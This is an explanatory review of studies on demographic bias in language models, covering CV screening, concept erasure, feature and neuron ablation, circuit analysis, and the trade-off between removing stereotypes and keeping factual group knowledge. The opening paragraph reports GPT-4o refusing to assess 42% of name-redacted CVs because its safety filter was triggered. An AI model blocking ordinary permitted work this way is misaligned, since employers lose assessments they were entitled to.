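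Employers can change the prompt or the CV instead. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested both on five models with 60 Japanese-format CVs. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference, much as in Karvonen and Marks's realistic prompts. Removing the names eliminated almost the entire gap, but GPT-4o then refused to assess 42% of the candidates because the redacted text triggered its safety filter. The study extends the earlier findings on bias and prompting to Japanese-format CVs, but it did not test edits to hidden states.

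Removing names is less effective when the rest of the CV reveals the group. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, added languages, hobbies and volunteer work to 100 anonymous CVs from Singapore and tested 18 models. The models could infer ethnicity and gender from these details and favoured CVs with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The evidence that a single edit to hidden states can work for several such proxies comes mainly from Karvonen and Marks's tests with names and colleges.

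Auditors face a similar restriction. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an auditor without access to the model can only change the inputs and compare the outputs. Cyberey and colleagues argue that such comparisons are not enough. When they changed an applicant's stated gender in a credit task, Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit differed by less than 1 point, but steering along a gender direction produced a difference of 5 points. They kept the steering within the range the model shows on ordinary text, so their result is more informative than results from edits many times larger. An auditor would still need to find real applications in which the model's dependence on the gender direction changes someone's credit rating.

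## Can a stereotype be removed while knowledge of demographic groups is kept?

A translation system often needs a person's gender, even though a hiring system doesn't. To translate "The doctor finished her shift" into German, a model has to choose *Ärztin*, the feminine form of "doctor", over *Arzt*. Race and sex can also help a medical model that has little other information about a patient. Ahsan and Wallace note that uterine fibroids and high blood pressure in pregnancy are more common among Black patients. An edit that makes gender or race unreadable would damage both the translation system and the medical model.

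### Tasks that need group information

Some questions about law and social facts also have right answers that depend on the group. The American military draft applies only to men, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions on such matters, including which groups are overrepresented in an occupation, who could claim asylum and which of two insults does more harm. The right answer distinguishes between groups in half of the questions and treats them alike in the rest.

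Most existing tests would not detect a model that ignores group differences. Of 37 fairness benchmarks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 32 reward equal treatment throughout. GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9B scored above 0.95 out of 1 on two of these, but rarely above 0.75 on the new questions.

Telling models to be unbiased usually made them worse at answering questions about real differences between groups. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would now answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to also distinguish between groups where they should not have.

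### Deleting a concept or cutting a link

Debiasing can therefore have two different aims. Suppose a model scores job applicants as

score = a × experience + b × group

Concept erasure aims to hide the group from every later computation. A narrower aim is to make b zero for this judgement and leave the group readable for translation, medicine or history. Ahsan and Wallace state this narrower aim for medicine, where they want to stop models from relying on race when it is irrelevant to the task, but not when it is relevant.

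A developer can sometimes keep gender stereotypes out of a model's decisions without losing its knowledge of gender, for example by erasing gender only while the model screens CVs. This is harder in a general-purpose assistant, where one conversation may include a CV, a translation and a question about the gender pay gap.

Another option is to erase gender from only some words. *Applying Intrinsic Debiasing on Downstream Tasks* (2024) tested this in machine translation. Debiasing improved the accuracy of translated gender by 3.7 percentage points in German and 2.8 in Hebrew, and it worked best when the researchers edited only profession names that are a single token. This reduces the influence of the stereotype attached to "doctor" while keeping the gender information in "her" that the translation needs. LEACE hardly affected translation quality, but INLP, which removes more dimensions, lowered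 it.

*Dual Debiasing* (Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil, 2025) presents an algorithm that reduces stereotypes while protecting factual gender cues. The paper reports less gender bias in English text and in translation. Whether this is possible in general depends on how much a model uses the same internal parts for stereotypes and for facts.

### Shan and Mueller's test

Shan and Mueller tested this in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. They gave the model lists of eight words and told it to write a label after each word. In the name tasks, it labelled 400 first names by race (Black, White, Asian or Hispanic) or by gender. These labels have right answers, so accuracy shows whether the model can still recognise groups. In the profession tasks, it labelled 41 occupations by race, gender or level of education. Race and gender are irrelevant there, because a job title such as "engineer" does not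 specify either.

Their criterion for successful debiasing uses the indirect effect (IE) of a feature f on a task T, the effect on the answer that attribution estimates:

IE(T, f) = 0 if f is irrelevant to the task

IE(T, f) ≠ 0 if f is relevant to the task

Setting a feature to zero removes its effect on every task, so this method can meet the criterion only if the model uses different features for stereotypes and for recognition. If one feature serves both, zeroing it to reduce the stereotype also removes its contribution to recognition.

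The researchers ranked sparse-autoencoder features separately by attribution and by correlation with a group label. They then removed one of four sets: the top 100 attribution features in each layer, the top 100 correlation features, the features in both of these sets, or the features in only the attribution set.

They measured bias in the profession tasks with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's labels for an occupation, P, with a reference distribution, R:

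KL(P‖R) = sum over labels c of P(c) × log [P(c) / R(c)]

The reference distribution gives every group an equal share for race and gender, and for education it is the actual distribution in American labour statistics. The reported values imply logarithms to base 2, so the gender score for an occupation is 0 if the model answers "male" half the time and 1 if it always gives the same answer. The maximum score for race is 2 because there are four groups.

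The table shows what happened when they removed features found in the name tasks.

| Features removed | Accuracy, race of names | Race divergence, professions | Accuracy, gender of names | Gender divergence, professions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 94.9% | 0.910 | 87.3% | 0.686 |
| Attribution | 92.9% | 0.599 | 88.0% | 0.644 |
| Correlation | 95.2% | 1.125 | 87.5% | 0.656 |
| Overlap | 95.1% | 1.784 | 87.5% | 0.688 |
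| Attribution outside the overlap | 93.1% | 0.615 | 88.1% | 0.638 |

Removing the attribution features lowered gender bias by 6.1% and raised name accuracy by 0.8% in relative terms. It lowered racial bias by 34.2% and accuracy by 2.1%. Removing only the overlap raised racial bias by 96%, and the model then gave most occupations the same race nearly every time.

In the education task, by contrast, removing the attribution features raised the divergence by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor" for almost everything. Its answers for counsellors went from 75% Master's degrees to 86% Bachelor's degrees. Shan and Mueller call this "prior collapse", meaning that the model falls back on the most common answer in its training data. Removing the correlation features instead lowered the divergence by 30.7%, but it made the model less accurate about lawyers. The share it labelled "Doctoral"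 fell from 100% to 43%, although practising law in the United States normally requires a professional doctorate.

### Which professions changed?

The 6.1% reduction in gender bias looks like a change in about three answers out of 328, with eight answers for each occupation. Nearly every occupation had exactly the same score before and after the edit. The main exceptions were cook (−0.59), CEO (−0.54) and supervisor (−0.54), which account for almost the entire reduction. Each of these drops is the size that one changed answer would produce. If a model gives the same answer eight times and then changes one, the score falls by 0.54, or by 0.59 if only seven answers are valid.

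The racial result is broader but varies by occupation. Divergence fell by 1.45 for sheriffs, 1.27 for engineers, 1.09 for cashiers and 0.99 for developers. It rose by 0.36 for janitors, 0.31 for sewers, 0.26 for carpenters and 0.16 for counsellors. An employer who used the edited model to screen carpenters could find it more biased than before, even though the average improved.

These scores also leave out invalid answers such as "Unknown". In the race–profession category, only 73.6% of labels were valid on average across the edits, so some of the changes in divergence may reflect which answers were excluded.

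### Is formal style a proxy?

Shan and Mueller examined what activates the strongest attribution features. The five examples they describe respond to dates and numbers, technical vocabulary, and programming syntax, not to names or racial terms. They conclude that formal and academic language acts as a proxy for competence, which the model associates with certain groups. On this account, removing the features breaks the stereotype without affecting the model's knowledge of names.

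The proxy idea is plausible because writing style can signal class or ethnicity, but the prompts contained only lists of names or occupations, with no formal or informal passages to compare. They also required a rigid format of words, dashes and line breaks, and features for code and numbers might respond to that format. The side effects fit this simpler explanation. Removing attribution features raised the output's perplexity by 30% on average, and Shan and Mueller use perplexity here mainly to detect untidy formatting. To test the proxy idea, researchers would need to describe the same person in formal and informal language and check whether the edit reduces the difference in the model's answers.

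### Is an equal split the right reference?

The prompts require the model to choose a gender for "nurse" but don't specify the purpose of the choice. If the aim is to guess correctly, the best answer is "female" every time, which gets the worst possible score of 1. If 90% of nurses are women and the model answers "female" 90% of the time, it scores 0.53. A model scores 0 only if it splits its answers evenly between "female" and "male", even though most nurses are women.

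Wang and colleagues distinguish descriptive questions, about how the world is, from normative questions, about how it should be. They set aside questions about associations because these could be read either way. The race and gender tasks here are about associations. The education task is descriptive, so the researchers compare it with real statistics.

An equal split is a reasonable target for a story generator, which should not make every engineer a man, but it is a poor target for factual questions. For race, it isn't obvious why four groups of very different sizes should each get a quarter of the jobs. Ahsan and Wallace found a similar problem when they had models invent patients. Switching off a race feature in Gemma-2 9B lowered the share of Black patients among invented patients with uterine fibroids from 99% to 73%. The 99% figure is clearly exaggerated, but fibroids really are more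 common in Black women, so a lower share is not always better.

Shan and Mueller also used a task with right answers, which avoids the problem. The task, Winogender, has 720 sentences in which the model has to work out whom a pronoun refers to. In 240 of them, the pronoun goes against the occupation's usual gender. Removing attribution features raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6% to 79.6%, while accuracy on the rest stayed at about 82–83%. This is their best evidence that an edit can weaken a stereotype without harming comprehension.

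However, the other three sets did almost as well, at 78.3% to 78.9%. One of them was the overlap, which had not reduced gender bias in the profession task. A comparison with randomly chosen features would help rule out a general disturbance as the cause.

### Are the mechanisms independent?

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotypes and legitimate recognition of demographic groups are "mechanistically independent", but in the same paper they describe racial bias as "deeply entangled" with that recognition. Their results for race fit the second description better.

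Removing the features that correlated with race in the profession task reduced accuracy at recognising the race associated with names from 94.9% to 81.1%, and increased racial bias by 11%. So the model uses some of those features to recognise the race associated with a name.

A feature's effect on the stereotype also depends on which other features are still active. The attribution set consists of the overlap and the attribution features outside it. Removing only the overlap raised racial divergence by 0.874, and removing only the other features lowered it by 0.295. If these effects simply added together, removing the whole set would have raised divergence by about 0.58, but divergence fell by 0.311.

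The result also did not hold after a small change to the prompt. When the model had to write the label before the word, every race edit increased racial bias, and name accuracy fell substantially. Results also differed in a smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, where attribution edits cut gender bias by about 24% but racial bias by less than 4%. This is roughly the reverse of the larger model's pattern, but the smaller model recognised race so poorly (61.8% accuracy) that its results are hard to interpret.

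The study shows only that, for one model and one prompt format, removing a particular set of features makes racial labels for occupations much more even while lowering name recognition by two points. This would have been impossible if the stereotype and the knowledge of demographic groups were completely entangled.

### Two searches for the location of bias

Other researchers have looked for bias in different parts of models and disagree about whether it is separable. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) studied edges, the connections that carry information between attention heads and feed-forward layers. They gave GPT-2 and Llama-2 openings such as "Afghan people are so" and added up the probabilities of positive words among the ten most likely continuations. For gender, they used sentences about professions and counted male words.

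To score an edge, they replaced the information it carries with what it would carry for a more neutral input, such as "Emirati people are so", and estimated how much the bias measure would change. They then made this replacement on the 400 to 3,000 highest-scoring edges and tested the models on two ordinary language tasks: judging whether sentences are grammatical, and finding the names of people, places and organisations.

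In GPT-2 Small, nationality bias fell by 35.9%, but performance fell by 22.6% on grammar and 20.4% on names. Chandna and colleagues conclude that bias shares components with general language ability. The evidence is weaker in Llama-2, the largest model they tested. With a slightly different opening, its nationality bias fell by 35.4% and its performance on both tasks changed by only 0.01%. Gender bias fell by 25% to 29%, and performance by 4% to 7%. The important edges also changed when the researchers added "As expected" to the nationality sentences or fine-tuned the models on Shakespeare, so an edit made for one version of a model may not work on the next.

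Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, reached the opposite conclusion for neurons in three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Christian" or "Muslim", and scored each neuron by

bias score = average over pairs of |mean activation for one sentence − mean activation for the other|

The researchers set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, at most 40 of the 131,072 in Llama-3.2-1B. That model kept an average of 99.49% of its original performance on five tests of general knowledge, reasoning and language modelling. The researchers take this as confirmation that demographic processing and general capabilities use separable circuits.

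That figure comes from runs that removed only five or 20 neurons, at most 0.015% of the total. Removing so few neurons would probably do little damage wherever they were, so the high figure provides little evidence about circuits. The removals did not reliably reduce bias either. Removing five religion neurons improved the model's BBQ score on ambiguous religion questions from 5.33 to 3.67 but worsened its score on disambiguated ones from 3.74 to 4.63. Removing 40 made both scores worse than they were before any removal.

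Martra and colleagues explain that their score does not reflect the direction of a neuron's effect, so it selects neurons that suppress a stereotype along with those that promote it. Removing five race neurons changed the model's output from a police officer threatening to shoot a Black man to the officer demanding to search him, but it also made the model write that a family's new neighbours hated them for not being white.

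The two studies therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One replaced hundreds or thousands of edges and found some damage to language ability, while the other removed a handful of neurons and found almost none. Neither tested whether the models kept their knowledge of demographic groups. The neuron score may even select neurons that carry such knowledge, because a neuron that only detects the word "Muslim" would also respond differently to the two sentences.

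### Stereotyped gender and factual gender

In *GKnow*, Veloso and Schütze (2026) tested models' knowledge of gender by comparing factual prompts, such as "The sister is nice, isn't", where the next word should be "she", with stereotyped ones, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". For each kind of prompt, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connections, in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B that reproduces at least 80% of the model's behaviour.

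The circuits for inferring gender from a stereotype and from a pronoun overlapped heavily. In Llama, the stereotype circuit was enough to reproduce all of the model's performance on the pronoun task. Some overlap is unavoidable, because both tasks end with the model producing the same words, "male" or "female". A model could learn separately that sisters are female and that nurses are usually women, and still use the same final steps to produce the answer.

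They then switched off the 50 neurons that contributed most to stereotyped gender predictions. The table shows Llama's preferred answers before and after.

| Prompts | Expected gender | Opposite gender | Neutral word |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stereotyped | 78.8% → 52.5% | 21.3% → 17.5% | 0% → 30.0% |
| Factual | 100% → 89.6% | 0% → 5.5% | 0% → 5.0% |

Removing the neurons also makes the model get about one in ten factual prompts wrong, and in some of these it gives the opposite gender. A test with only stereotyped prompts would miss these errors and make the removal look like a clear success. Veloso and Schütze call the entanglement of stereotypes and factual gender severe, and warn against using neuron removal as the only method of debiasing. Stereotyped answers fell considerably more than factual ones, so the two are at least partly separable, but a translation system that failed to treat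 "sister" as female one time in ten would be hard to use.

Their result is more directly relevant than Shan and Mueller's name test to tasks such as translation, which depend on the meaning of words like "sister" and "her". The methods also differ. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and sparse autoencoders are designed partly to separate these, so editing features might be more precise than editing neurons. Nobody has yet tried both edits on the same model with the same factual questions.

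### Adding knowledge instead of removing it

If the same parts of a model support both stereotypes and facts, strengthening its knowledge of bias may be safer than deleting those parts. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) argues that the neurons behind biased answers are often entangled with language and reasoning, so its method instead amplifies neurons that hold knowledge about what bias is. Across three models, the method ranked first or second in debiasing among those compared and largely preserved general ability. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that a model gave fewer stereotyped answers when it represented a question as being about race.

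A model may also have the knowledge but fail to apply it. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often detect relevant differences between groups but default to equal treatment because it is the easier rule. Its method has the model first identify which differences matter in the situation, then decide. This significantly outperformed asking for the decision directly, on four benchmarks and ten models. The method needs no access to hidden states and leaves the model's knowledge of groups intact.
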